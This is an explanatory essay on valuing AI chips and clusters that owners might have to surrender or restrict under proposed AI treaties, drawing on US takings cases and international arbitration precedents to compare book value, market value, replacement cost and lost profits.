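# How to value AI chips and clusters that owners must surrender: book value, market value, replacement cost and lost profits

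## What would be surrendered, and the ways to price it

Compensation for surrendered AI hardware is the money a government would pay the owners of specialised AI chips if it bought, moved or destroyed the chips or restricted their use. Compensation matters because several proposed international agreements would control AI by controlling the chips that train and run it, and most of those chips are private property. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. Treaties that protect foreign investors generally require a state to pay when it takes their property, which international lawyers call expropriation.

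A two-year-old machine has one value in its owner's accounts and another on the second-hand market. The price of its successor is a third figure, and the income the owner expected from renting the machine out gives a fourth, usually higher. Courts, tribunals and governments have had to choose among such figures for ships, landfills, oil concessions and mines, and their choice has sometimes changed the amount owed several-fold.

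### Chips, clusters and the people who own them

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Researchers and treaty drafters usually count chips in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from the research group Epoch AI, counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. The unit measures rated speed, which Epoch AI cautions does not perfectly reflect real performance. A government that paid a flat sum per H100-equivalent would overpay for some chips and underpay for others.

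AI chips run inside servers. Nvidia's own H100 server weighs up to 130 kilograms and holds eight of the chips, two ordinary processors, two terabytes of memory, disks, network cards and six power supplies. A cluster is a set of servers joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job, and the biggest clusters fill whole data centres. A data centre with a capacity of one gigawatt costs about $38 billion up front, and servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning it, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A government that took only the servers would leave the owner with a very expensive building that has cooling equipment and its own substation but no servers to use them.

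Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. The best-known AI developers mostly rent. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but both owned very little of that hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A machine's location doesn't establish who owns it either, because a customer can own a cluster outright and keep it in someone else's commercial data centre, as Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* explains.

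Debt adds a further complication, because some clusters are collateral for loans and others belong to joint ventures or special purpose vehicles (companies that exist to hold a particular asset). In August 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced partnerships with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital for AI hardware. The hardware will be collateral for new debt, Gillespie (2026) reported in *Fortune*. *AI chip financing*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains that a finance vehicle buys the chips from Nvidia and keeps title to them, while the user pays rent that services the vehicle's debt. Nvidia promises that the chips will keep at least 25% of their original value during the lease, and it absorbs the first losses if they do not.

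For a single leased chip, a government might face claims from the vehicle that holds title, the lenders behind it, and the tenant whose products run on the chip. A payment equal to the chip's price may satisfy the vehicle and its lenders, but it does not compensate the tenant, whose loss is counted only if the valuation includes lost profits.

### What the proposals offer owners

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of AI training and track chips to verify the cap.

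Article V of the draft applies to any set of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Two of the eight-chip servers described above equal that limit, and a third in the same building would put the owner over it. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would cover many owners besides the technology giants. Each country would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to gather these clusters into declared facilities that inspectors can visit.

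Owners would keep title. A large data centre could stay where it is, in private hands, with monitoring added. Small clusters might have to move into a bigger facility, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The version of the treaty on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the same terms.

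Scher and colleagues discuss payment in two places. In the notes on precedents for Article V, they suggest that the United States might centralise chips under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes "so long as it pays appropriate compensation". In Appendix D, they sketch "storage and compensation programs". Governments could buy chips outright, or owners could keep control of chips they house in a monitored facility, possibly in return for subsidised electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them and runs them in secret. Scher and colleagues rate these programmes as most useful, within each country, for clusters of about 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, which satellites and electricity records will not reveal.

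Neither passage names a measure of value. The draft does not say what a "reduced" price is reduced from. The word "appropriate" does not help much. American courts have long interpreted the Constitution's phrase, "just compensation", but "appropriate compensation" comes from international law. The World Bank's *Guidelines on the Treatment of Foreign Direct Investment*, a non-binding text from 1992, treat compensation as appropriate if it is "adequate, effective and prompt", and as adequate if it is based on fair market value. But governments that wanted to pay less have also relied on the word "appropriate".

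A 2026 post on an AI safety blog proposed a more drastic step, which was to get rid of advanced chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the companies involved and pay people who turned in chips that the authorities had lost track of, perhaps with a big mark-up. Again, the proposal doesn't specify what value the mark-up would be added to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a milder approach based on payment in kind, with tax incentives or infrastructure support for universities and small start-ups that moved their chips into large data centres.

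### The measures of value

Book value is what the owner paid for an asset, less the depreciation recorded in its accounts. An official can check it against invoices and balance sheets, so it is cheap to administer. But accountants choose the depreciation schedule in advance, based on a guess about how long the machine will last. That guess matters a great deal for AI hardware. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre puts the annual cost at about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

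Fair market value is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, with neither forced to deal. It is a standard rather than a method of calculation. An appraiser can take the figure from recent sales if the asset trades often, but otherwise has to estimate it from costs or income. The other measures on this list can therefore be either alternatives to market value or ways to estimate it. The figure also depends on whether the item for sale is a loose chip, a server, or a running cluster with power and customers.

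Replacement cost is today's price of the same asset, or of one that does the same work. An owner who is paid the price of a new machine for a used one makes a gain, so valuers often prefer depreciated replacement cost, which deducts for the asset's age, wear and obsolescence. Both versions assume that the owner can buy a replacement. Under MIRI's draft, nobody could sell or transfer AI chips without authorisation from the treaty's technical body, so an owner might be paid but unable to replace the chips.

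Lost profits are the income the owner would have earned from the asset if nobody had taken it. To express several years of such income as one sum today, valuers use a discounted cash flow (DCF) calculation. Write CFₜ for the net income expected in year t, and r for the discount rate, which is the yearly return an investor would demand for waiting and for bearing the risk. The present value is then

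PV = Σ CFₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

where the sum runs over every year in which the asset would still have earned something. An award that added the full DCF value to the full market price would normally pay twice for the same thing, since a buyer's price already includes the income that the buyer expects.

DCF makes most sense for a going concern, meaning a business valued as a working whole with a record of earnings. The World Bank guidelines apply this idea by assigning DCF value to a going concern with a proven record of profit. An enterprise that is not a proven going concern and is demonstrably unprofitable gets liquidation value, which is what its assets would fetch in a closing-down sale, less its debts. Other assets get replacement value "in their actual state", or book value if it was assessed recently enough to stand in for replacement value.

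If a government applied that rule to AI hardware, owners of identical chips would receive different sums. A cloud company whose accounts show several years of profit from rentals could claim its future income. A start-up that had only recently switched on its first cluster would have no such record, and would probably receive only the cost of replacing its used machines with other used ones.

The last measure, option value, is the hardest to estimate. It is the value of being able to act later, for example by expanding if demand grows or switching off if it falls. A discounted cash flow valuation based on a single forecast leaves it out.

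### One chip, five prices

This example uses invented, round figures. An owner bought a chip two years ago for $30,000 and depreciates it in equal steps over six years. Used chips of the same kind sell for $12,000. A new machine that does the same work costs $15,000. The owner expects to earn $10,000 a year in rent for three more years, after running costs such as electricity, and uses a discount rate of 10%.

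| Measure | Working | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Book value | $30,000 less two years at $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Fair market value | Price of the same chip, used | $12,000 |
| Replacement cost | Price of a new machine that does the same work | $15,000 |
| Depreciated replacement cost | $15,000 less two-sixths for age | $10,000 |
| DCF | $9,091 + $8,264 + $7,513 | about $24,900 |

The highest figure is two and a half times the lowest, even though each was calculated honestly. Some of the figures are more sensitive to assumptions than others. If the accountants had assumed a life of three years instead of six, book value would be $10,000. If rent falls from $10,000 to $7,000 and then $4,000, as it might when faster chips arrive, the DCF value drops to about $17,900. With steady rent and a discount rate of 20%, it is about $21,100.

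The gap between $12,000 and $24,900 looks odd. A buyer who paid the used price and actually collected $10,000 a year would earn about 65% a year, and investors would usually bid up the price of anything that returned that much. One explanation is that buyers doubt the rent will last. Another is that much of the rent comes from things other than the chip, such as a site with a power connection or a customer who has signed for three years.

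The second explanation matters for compensation. An owner who loses the chip but keeps the site and the customer can install a $15,000 replacement, so the loss is roughly $15,000 plus the income missed before it is running. If the treaty forbids the replacement, the site and the contract become useless too, and the claim for $24,900 is much stronger.

The owner would also surrender option value. Suppose the chip could run for a fourth year, in which net rent is equally likely to be a gain of $6,000 or a loss of $2,000. The average is $2,000, worth about $1,370 today at 10%. But the owner would switch the chip off in the bad case, which raises the average to $3,000, worth about $2,050 today. The option to switch it off is therefore worth about $680. The option to build a second cluster next door if demand rises sharply could be worth far more, but its value would be far harder for an owner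 to prove.

### Purchase, destruction, relocation and limits on use

These sums assume that the owner loses the chip completely. Under the proposals that would happen to some owners and not to others.

If the government buys a working chip, it can run it in a monitored facility or sell it to somebody who will, but if the chip is destroyed, the government gets nothing back. MIRI's draft even prohibits salvaging or reselling components unless the technical body allows it. The owner loses the same amount either way, so a rule that compensates owners for their losses would set the same payment for both, although destruction costs the taxpayer more.

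A broken chip has almost no market value, but a government would buy it because somebody else might repair it. Payments for broken chips, like a mark-up paid for hidden chips, reward owners for cooperating, so the owner's loss is a poor guide to how large these payments should be.

Forced relocation costs much less. If the move keeps the invented chip idle for two months and costs $500 in transport and installation, the owner loses about $2,200, plus any increase in hosting fees. Subsidised electricity could plausibly cover that, which may be why payment in kind often appears in the proposals for small owners.

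A limit on use leaves the chip in place but restricts what it may do. MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and puts runs above 10²² under supervision. Suppose the ban cuts the invented chip's rent from $10,000 a year to $6,000. Discounted at 10%, the loss over three years is about $9,900. Book value and replacement cost cannot measure this loss, because both price a whole machine, which the owner still has. Only comparing market value or expected income before and after the limit can measure it. At the extreme, MIRI notes that a facility must shut down if inspectors cannot verify what its chips are doing, in which case the owner would keep title to the chips but earn nothing from them.

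This last category probably determines how much compensation is owed. Scher and colleagues point out that a small number of large facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips, and their draft would let most of those facilities keep operating in place under supervision. Most of the hardware would therefore be restricted rather than bought. Governments commonly treat restrictions on use as ordinary regulation, for which they owe nothing. The World Bank guidelines extend the duty to pay to measures with "similar effects" to a taking, but a restriction that cuts a chip's rental income by 40% has a much smaller effect than seizing the chip.

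Compensation can also depend on fault. Under Article XI of MIRI's draft, the coalition's governing council could require a country that broke the rules to give up AI hardware. The World Bank guidelines would reduce or cancel compensation where a state takes property as a penalty for the investor's own breach of existing law. Withdrawal is more awkward because private owners would lose their covered clusters as a result of their government's decision. A country that left the treaty would have to send those clusters abroad, into custody that the council approves, or permanently disable them.

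### The valuation date

Every measure also needs a valuation date, the day whose prices and expectations determine the sum owed. The choice of date might change the figure for land by a few per cent, but it matters more for chips because they lose value much faster. The invented chip loses $5,000 of book value every year regardless of the market, and one quarter of falling rents could reduce its DCF value by more than that.

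The taking itself also moves prices. Once buyers expect a treaty, they may refuse to pay $12,000 for a used chip that inspectors will soon supervise, and its price might fall to $7,000. Prices could also rise, because MIRI's draft would halt production at any chip factory that the coalition cannot monitor, making existing chips scarcer. The World Bank guidelines address this by fixing value immediately before the taking, or immediately before the decision to take became publicly known. Many legal systems similarly use a no-scheme rule, which excludes any rise or fall in value caused by the taking programme.

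It is hard to say when a decision like this becomes public. Scher and colleagues imagine a treaty that arrives in stages, starting with a joint declaration by heads of state, followed by confidential disclosures and trial inspections, and then formal limits. Traders would adjust their prices at each stage. If the valuation date is the day the treaty enters into force, owners will already have borne most of any fall in prices or gained most of any rise. A date before the declaration avoids this, but the prices might be several years old by the time anyone pays.

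Owners would also come under the regime on different days. Article V sets a deadline of 120 days, but under Appendix D monitors would reach clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, while the smallest could take up to two years. If each owner's chips were valued on the day of surrender, a university that gave up the invented chip after two years would see its book value fall from $20,000 to $10,000 while it waited. A single valuation date for everyone would remove the difference, but it would also pay the university for two years of wear from its own use.

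## Requisitioned ships and pepper: market value in a shortage

During the two world wars, the United States government took ships and goods from private owners when many other buyers wanted them. Prices had risen, partly because the government was buying and seizing the same things. The owners asked for the full wartime price, and the government replied that it should not have to pay for a shortage it had helped cause.

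### The American rule

Under the ordinary rule, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Olson v. United States* (1934), the owner receives the property's market value at the time of the taking, in money. What the owner paid does not matter, so the owner keeps any gain from having bought cheaply and bears any loss from having paid a speculative price. In *L. Vogelstein & Co., Inc. v. United States* (1923), the Court had already limited a company to the market price for its copper, although long-term contracts obliged the company to pay its own suppliers more. An owner who had bought chips at the top of the market would likewise receive only their market value at the time of the taking, whatever their book value.

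*Olson* arose from a 1925 treaty in which the United States and Great Britain agreed to let the Lake of the Woods, on the border between Minnesota and Canada, rise to a fixed level. The United States agreed to pay landowners on its side. The owners wanted their compensation to reflect the value of the lake for generating power, because their shoreline now helped to form a reservoir. They offered to prove that the raised lake added about 200,000 horsepower of generating capacity at the dams downstream, worth more than $1 million a year. The trial judge told the jury to value the land for farming or, in Olson's own case, possibly as a fishing station, and the Supreme Court agreed with him.

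More than 775 people owned land below the new water level in Minnesota alone. Some 700 others owned shoreland in Ontario, and Indian bands and several governments held much of the rest. No private buyer could have acquired the right to flood all of it, so none would have paid extra for one piece. The land's value as a reservoir existed only for a taker that could compel every owner, and American law does not compensate owners for value to the taker. By the same reasoning, chip owners could not claim a share of what a treaty is worth to the governments that sign it. A coalition may believe that supervising all the world's large clusters will prevent a catastrophe, but an ordinary buyer of one cluster would pay nothing for that benefit.

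*Olson* also excludes any element of value that results from the taking itself. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this exclusion to a price that had risen because of the government's plans, and so set out the American form of the no-scheme rule. A federal dam in California was going to flood a railway line, and surveyors had staked out alternative routes by March 1936. One crossed brush land where a settlement called Boomtown then grew up. Congress gave the project its final authorisation in August 1937, and the government took strips of land for the new line in December 1938. The trial judge made the witnesses and the jury leave out any rise in value after August 1937 that was due to the project, and the Supreme Court upheld him. The jury awarded three co-owners less than the $850 each had already received on account, and they had to repay the difference.

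If the land was probably within the project from the time the government committed to it, the owner could not keep a rise in price, because the rise was only speculation about what the government would have to pay. If the land was nearby and the government later enlarged the project to include it, the owner could keep the rise.

That distinction could matter for small sets of chips. Under MIRI's draft, people could use sets below the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents without supervision, so these sets might well become more valuable. If the coalition later lowered the threshold to eight, owners of the newly covered sets could cite *Miller* and ask for the higher price. They would probably lose if everyone had expected the change.

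*Miller* is less helpful on when a treaty made in stages would count as a commitment. The President approved the California project in December 1935 and Congress voted money for it in 1936, but the trial judge used the later date of its final authorisation. A joint declaration by heads of state seems more like those early steps, so a court that followed *Miller* closely might let owners keep any value their chips gained between the declaration and ratification.

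### The tug MacArthur

In March 1942 a man named Cors bought a worn-out steam tug, built in 1895, from the Coast Guard for $2,875. He did part of the repair work himself, which kept the repair bill down to $5,699.78 and his total spending to $8,574.78. That October the War Shipping Administration, the agency in charge of merchant shipping, requisitioned the tug, and the Navy used it to heat fuel oil and pump it into warships. The agency offered $9,000. Cors took three-quarters of the offer, as the statute allowed, and sued for a total of $20,000.

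The Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the federal government, found that the tug would have sold for $15,500 on the open market and awarded that sum. It also found that the war had raised the price by $5,000, because harbours were busier and the government needed vessels. The government therefore admitted owing only $10,500. One estimate put the cost of replacing the tug at $56,000, but Cors did not ask for that amount.

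In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award by five votes to four. Under the requisition statute, the value of a ship could not "be deemed enhanced by the causes necessitating the taking". Justice William Douglas held that the Constitution set the same standard on these facts. He reasoned that when the government urgently needs something, its demand outruns supply and the market price is no longer a fair guide. He called the excess a "hold-up value" that the government had created and should not have to pay.

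Douglas adopted a rule that an advisory board of three judges had written for the shipping agency. The agency should deduct any rise in price due to the government's need for vessels, its earlier takings of similar vessels, or a reasonable likelihood of further takings. It should not deduct a general rise in prices or earnings. Douglas also limited the deduction to the government's effect on the market for the type of vessel taken. If the government's demand for cargo ships raised the price of rowboats, it could not deduct that rise when it took a rowboat.

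The Supreme Court did not fix a sum, because the Court of Claims had never separated the effect of the government's demand on the tug's price from the effect of busy harbours. Cors was also entitled to any value he had added with his own labour, which complicated the calculation. The Court of Claims ruled again in *Cors v. United States* (1951), nearly eight and a half years after the government took the tug.

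Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the deduction rested on an economic mistake. He reasoned that the government's need had not affected the price of the first tugs it took. The remaining tugs then rose in price because harbour operators needed them, and they would have risen just as much if a growing private company had bought the first ones. Any owner could have sold at the new price even if the government had taken no more vessels. Frankfurter would have excluded only the gains of people speculating on a high award, and he saw no sign of speculation here, since the government itself had sold this tug seven months earlier. He also doubted that anyone could measure how much of a wartime price rise the government had caused.

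Frankfurter has the better argument about the owner's loss. Cors could have sold the tug to a harbour operator for $15,500, and $10,500 would not have bought him another like it. Paying him $10,500 is hard to reconcile with the statement in *Olson* that an owner should be as well off in money as if nobody had taken the property. Douglas's reply is essentially about fairness to taxpayers, and is strongest when a few people own most of something that everyone needs.

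Judge Learned Hand, who sat on the advisory board, had pressed that point at a hearing in 1943. He asked whether a society that foresees a shortage must either seize the goods at once or pay whatever the shortage later makes them worth, or whether it could instead announce a date after which owners would earn no more "scarcity profit". Hand said the Constitution might protect such profit, and left the question open. The Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor, had ruled that compensation should exclude any rise in value after 8 September 1939 that was directly caused by the limited emergency the President proclaimed that day. The advisory board gave that date no special weight.

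A treaty could include a cut-off date, which would be much easier to administer than Douglas's rule. But it would also deny owners gains that had nothing to do with the treaty, unless somebody still separated the causes of the price increase.

### Pepper under a price ceiling

The government can also hold a price down by law before it takes the goods. Commodities Trading Corporation began stockpiling black pepper in 1933. Pepper prices moved in fairly regular cycles, because growers planted more when prices were high and new plants took about four years to bear. The company planned to hold its stock until prices rose. In December 1941 the government capped the price of pepper close to its market price. The war then cut off most imports. By September 1943 American importers held only about 28 million pounds, of which the company owned 17 million. By early 1944 pepper was no longer for sale.

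The War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of pepper in May 1944. The government allowed $50,266.76 for it, roughly the ceiling price, according to the U.S. Court of Claims' *Commodities Trading Corporation v. United States* (1949). The other possible valuations were much higher.

| Basis | Cents per pound | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling price, offered by the government | 6.63 | $50,000 |
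| Company's stated cost, with storage and interest | 12.7 | $97,000 |
| Court of Claims award | 15 | $114,000 |
| Company's claim | 22 | $167,000 |
| Market price after controls ended in 1946 | 50 to 60 | $380,000 to $456,000 |

The Court of Claims had awarded more than the ceiling price, mainly because of what it called "retention value", a form of option value. The price law did not force anybody to sell, so the company could have waited until controls ended and sold for whatever buyers would then pay.

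In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp. et al* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower court and ordered payment at the ceiling price. Justice Hugo Black first noted that the law required ceilings to be generally fair and let courts review them. Most businesses had to sell at the ceiling or not at all, so the ceiling was the only value their goods had. Governments were buying about half of the nation's output, and if courts regularly awarded more than the ceiling, owners would hold back essential goods and wait for the government to requisition them.

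Black had two main objections to retention value. First, nobody in 1944 knew how long the war would last, when Congress would lift controls or what pepper would then sell for. He thought the 15-cent figure was a rough compromise between the ceiling and the claim, with little connection to any forecast. Second, the rule would have favoured owners who could afford to store non-perishable goods, and those who refused to sell would have received more than those who had sold to the government out of a sense of duty.

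Black accepted that exceptional circumstances might justify using forecasts to work out a present price. He also accepted that a free-market price already includes some of the value of waiting, because a buyer who expects pepper to cost more next year will pay more for it today. But a price ceiling makes it illegal for buyers to pay extra for the chance of a later rise. The ceiling price therefore includes none of that value, however large it is, and the owner gets nothing for it under Black's rule.

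The company's costs did not help it either. The government said that the company had deliberately handed over its most expensive bags, and that the average cost of its whole stock was below the ceiling. Black did not decide whether this was true, because cost was irrelevant, as it had been for the copper in *Vogelstein*. He left room for owners who could prove a special hardship, but held that this company had not proved one.

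Frankfurter and Justice Robert Jackson both dissented in part, though they too rejected retention value. Frankfurter argued that courts respect market prices because they result from free bargaining, which ceiling prices do not. He would have considered the company's costs, fairly measured, if they were above the ceiling. Jackson objected that the government could now set a price on the basis that nobody had to sell, then force a sale at that price. In his dissent in *United States v. John J. Felin & Co., Inc.* (1948), a case about pork, he had warned that if a ceiling also fixed constitutional compensation, officials might have to set every ceiling high enough to satisfy the Constitution.

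### Ships that were still being built

From July 1915 Norwegian investors ordered ships from American yards, paying in instalments as the work went on. German submarines were sinking merchant ships, so a place in a shipyard's queue became valuable and investors resold contracts at a profit. On 3 August 1917, four months after the United States entered the war, the US government's Emergency Fleet Corporation requisitioned 437 steel vessels, nearly all the large ships under construction in the country. Norway brought fifteen claims to arbitration, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration decided in *Norwegian Shipowners’ Claims* (1922).

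| | Claimed, before interest | Offered | Awarded, with five years' interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen claims | $13,223,185 | $2,679,220 | $11,995,000 |
| Claim 6, a ship due in about eight weeks | $2,478,960 | $1,184,700 | $2,890,000 |
| Claim 15, a ship whose keel was never laid | $451,875 | $22,260 | $205,000 |

With compound interest, Norway's claim came to about $18 million. The tribunal awarded each claimant a lump sum that included interest at a rate it did not disclose. If the rate was 6% simple interest a year, the award before interest was about $9.2 million, which is 70% of the claim before interest and more than three times the offer.

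The two sides were so far apart because they disagreed about what the United States had taken. The American lawyers said it had taken only physical things: hulls, steel and machinery. They argued that the contracts had lapsed because a government order made them impossible to perform, and that the owners could not recover for that. The tribunal concluded that the United States had taken the contracts themselves, because the Fleet Corporation had stepped into the buyers' place. It had told the yards to finish the ships to the same plans, paid only the instalments still outstanding, and kept the benefit of almost $2.5 million that the Norwegian side had already paid.

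In 1924 the U.S. Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about a Brooks-Scanlon Corporation ship order that the Fleet Corporation had requisitioned under the same 1917 Act. The Court observed that the government had obtained the ship early and at a contract price far below prices at the time of the requisition.

The tribunal aimed to award the fair market value of the contracts on 6 October 1917, the day the Americans told Norway's envoy that they would keep the ships. It would not accept speculative prices as a legal basis for compensation, and it refused to increase the award for claimants who had bought their contracts at a mark-up after the August order. But it also thought it unjust to give much weight to ship prices and hire rates that governments had held down during the war. Its treatment of controlled prices was the opposite of that in the pepper decision.

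The tribunal did not show how it calculated its figures from these principles. It only listed what it had considered, including the original price, the instalments paid, the reputation of the yard, the promised and expected delivery dates, and the share of materials on hand. The American arbitrator, who thought his colleagues had exceeded their powers, refused to attend when they announced the award. In a letter that the U.S. State Department published as *The Secretary of State to President Harding*, Secretary of State Charles Hughes found the award confused and poorly reasoned, particularly on the amounts, but advised Harding to pay because the United States had agreed to be bound. The case is good authority for treating an undelivered order as property, but it provides no formula for valuing chips.

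### Scarcity rents and export controls

Suppose the invented chip from the previous section, with a used price of $12,000, sells for $18,000 by the time a government takes it. Competition among AI companies has added $4,000, and the government's own purchases have added $2,000. Under *Cors* the owner would get $16,000. Frankfurter would probably have awarded the full $18,000. The owner would receive the $4,000 under either approach, because a rise from private demand is part of ordinary market value. Owners could therefore keep most of a scarcity rent, the extra income an asset earns because supply cannot keep up with demand.

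Real prices will be harder to divide. Governments buy computing for their own agencies and support the construction of data centres, so their demand was part of the market before anyone proposed a treaty. The rule in *Cors* would exclude the effect of demand connected with the taking, but tracing that effect could delay payment for years, as it did for the tug. Five companies also own most of the world's AI computing capacity, which is the kind of concentration that worried Hand.

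The halt to unmonitored chip production in MIRI's draft could raise the price of existing chips even if the government bid for none. Douglas wrote about extraordinary demand, so his words do not quite cover a rise caused by restricted supply. The broader language in *Miller*, that owners should not gain by speculating on the effects of government activity, comes closer. A court would probably deduct the rise if the halt and the taking were part of the same programme.

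Export controls have the opposite effect. A chip might sell for $12,000 at home but $20,000 in a country to which exports are banned. If the government takes the chip, *Olson* supports a value of $12,000, because that is what a lawful buyer would pay. The pepper decision also supports the lower figure. Jackson had pointed out that world pepper prices were far above the American ceiling, but the majority still awarded only the ceiling price.

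An owner before an international tribunal could cite the Norwegian award, which gave little weight to prices that governments had pushed down. Even in an American court, the pepper decision does not fit export controls exactly. Congress required price ceilings to be fair to sellers generally, but an export control is meant to keep goods from certain buyers and need not be fair to sellers. But domestic buyers and sellers can still bargain freely over the price under an export control, which they could not do under a ceiling, so Frankfurter's objection to prices set by decree is weaker here.

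The outcome would depend largely on when and why the government imposed the control. An owner who could show that the government had imposed it to buy the chips cheaply would have a strong claim to the higher price. But a control that had been in force for years for reasons of military security would look like part of the ordinary legal background. Frankfurter himself quoted an older opinion saying that government could hardly go on if it had to pay for every loss of value caused by a change in the general law.

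The owner might also argue that the controls were temporary and that it could have stored the chip until they ended. The Supreme Court's objections to retention value apply in full, and the argument is even weaker for chips than for pepper. Pepper has no "age value", as Frankfurter put it, so a bag from 1933 was as good as a new one, but a chip stored for three years will compete with newer and faster chips.

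### Orders that are paid for but not delivered

Buyers of AI hardware may have large sums tied up in orders when a treaty takes effect. The Norwegian award suggests how to value them. The tribunal subtracted the instalments that the buyer still owed from the market value of the contract. Ignoring the short delay before delivery, this gives:

Value of an order = market price for the same delivery date − instalments still owed

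Suppose a buyer has ordered 1,000 chips at $30,000 each, and has paid $9,000 per chip and owes $21,000. If other buyers would now pay $36,000 for a chip with the same delivery date, the order is worth $15,000 per chip, or $15 million in total. A scheme that only refunds instalments would return $9 million, so it would underpay buyers when the market has risen. If the market price had instead fallen to $26,000, the order would be worth $5 million, and the same refund would overpay the buyer.

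The owner of the nearly finished ship in claim 6 received far more, even as a share of the amount claimed, than the owner of a ship that existed only on paper. A similar scheme for chips would presumably pay more for an order due next week than for a place in next year's queue, and would consider whether the supplier usually delivered on time. Norwegians who bought contracts after August 1917 got nothing for the mark-up, and traders who bought chip orders after governments announced a treaty could expect the same.

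Claim 15 is the most useful precedent for a buyer whose chips will never be made. The US government suspended work on that ship in January 1919 and cancelled it that August, before the keel was laid, and still had to pay $205,000. But the Fleet Corporation had first taken over the contract. If a treaty only closed a chip factory, no government would take over the customer's contract or keep the customer's money. The American argument that the contract had lapsed would then be much stronger, and the customer might have to pursue the manufacturer for the deposit.

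### When the government is not bidding

The wartime cases fit best where a government takes over working chips and runs them in its own facility. The government then wants to use the chips, as the Navy wanted to use the tug, and it competes with other users for a limited supply. A voluntary programme that bought chips at market prices would also add to demand, even if officials planned to crush every chip afterwards.

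A state that bans a use drives customers away, which lowers the price. Because the state isn't bidding for the goods, it creates no hold-up value for a court to deduct. In the previous section's example, the expectation of a treaty cut the price of a used chip from $12,000 to $7,000. An owner who surrendered the chip under the ban would want the court to apply the no-scheme rule to add back the $5,000 that the expected treaty had removed.

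That question did not arise in *Miller* or *Cors*, because in both cases the government's activity had raised prices. The principle behind them favours the owner, who should be left as well off as if there had been no taking and so should not bear a loss that the taking caused. *Olson* is a small precedent for the same view. Dams in Canada had flooded the Minnesota shore for years before the treaty, and the government neither sought nor was entitled to a discount for the damage. But that flooding was a trespass, whereas a treaty limit on AI training would be lawful.

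The owner would also have to show that there had been a taking. Nobody doubted that the government had taken the tug and the pepper, because it had carried them off and used them. An owner whose chips stay in the rack under new restrictions would find a taking harder to prove, and some governments have banned kinds of property outright without paying the owners.

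## Church camps, a landfill and a laundry: replacement cost and business losses in US law

An owner who receives full market value can still end up worse off. A replacement may cost far more than the old property would have sold for, or the owner's business may fail without the property. American courts usually refuse to award extra compensation for either loss. Several of their reasons depend on the owner being able to buy something similar with the money, which an owner of AI chips could not do if a treaty stopped people from buying them.

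### The camps and the landfill

The Lutheran Church's Southeastern Pennsylvania Synod ran three nonprofit summer camps along the Delaware River. In June 1970 the federal government began proceedings to take the land for a public recreation project, and offered $485,400. The Synod asked for about $5.8 million, which it said was the cost of building equivalent camps elsewhere. It argued that the cost was so high because new camps would have to meet regulations from which the old ones were exempt. A jury put the market value at $740,000.

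In *United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Synod was entitled only to the market value of its camps. Justice Thurgood Marshall conceded that this might not pay for new ones. He compared the existing camps to an old family house built to its owner's tastes, which would rarely sell for enough to build another like it. His main objection to replacement cost was that nothing obliged the Synod to rebuild. It could take the $5.8 million and never open another camp, or build new camps and sell them. He also refused to count the camps' value to the community, because the Synod did not hold its land in trust for the public. By the same reasoning, a university could not claim extra for a cluster because its research benefits everyone.

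The city of Duncanville, Texas, seemed to have a stronger claim because it had a legal duty to replace what it lost. In 1978 the government took about 50 acres that the city had used as a landfill since 1969. The city bought and developed a new 113.7-acre site and asked for everything it had spent, more than $1,276,000. A jury found that the old landfill had a market value of $225,000 and that a reasonable substitute would cost $723,624. In *United States v. 50 Acres of Land* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the city was owed only the market value. Justice John Paul Stevens thought the city's duty to replace its landfill no more compelling than a family's need for a new home after the government takes its old one.

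As a compromise, an appeals court had suggested paying for the substitute minus a deduction for its better quality, which is close to depreciated replacement cost. Stevens objected that the calculation would be complicated and might just be a roundabout way of finding the market value. The figures in the case support his second point. The new site could hold 2.1 million cubic yards of waste, and the old one had room for another 650,000, or 31% as much. Taking 31% of $723,624 gives about $224,000, which is within about $1,000 of the market value the jury found.

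For the hypothetical chip from the first section, an American court would almost certainly award the used price of $12,000 rather than the $15,000 price of a new machine. Stevens left open whether evidence of replacement cost could help prove market value, but a court would have little need for that evidence if used chips sell often enough.

### Property that nobody buys

Under a narrow exception to the market-value rule, courts may use another measure if market value is too difficult to find, or if paying it would be manifestly unjust to the owner or the public. Marshall gave roads and sewers as examples of property that sells too rarely to have a reliable price. The camps did not qualify because the government's expert had found 11 recent sales of similar camps nearby. Nor did the landfill, since waste companies and other cities were looking for sites in the area.

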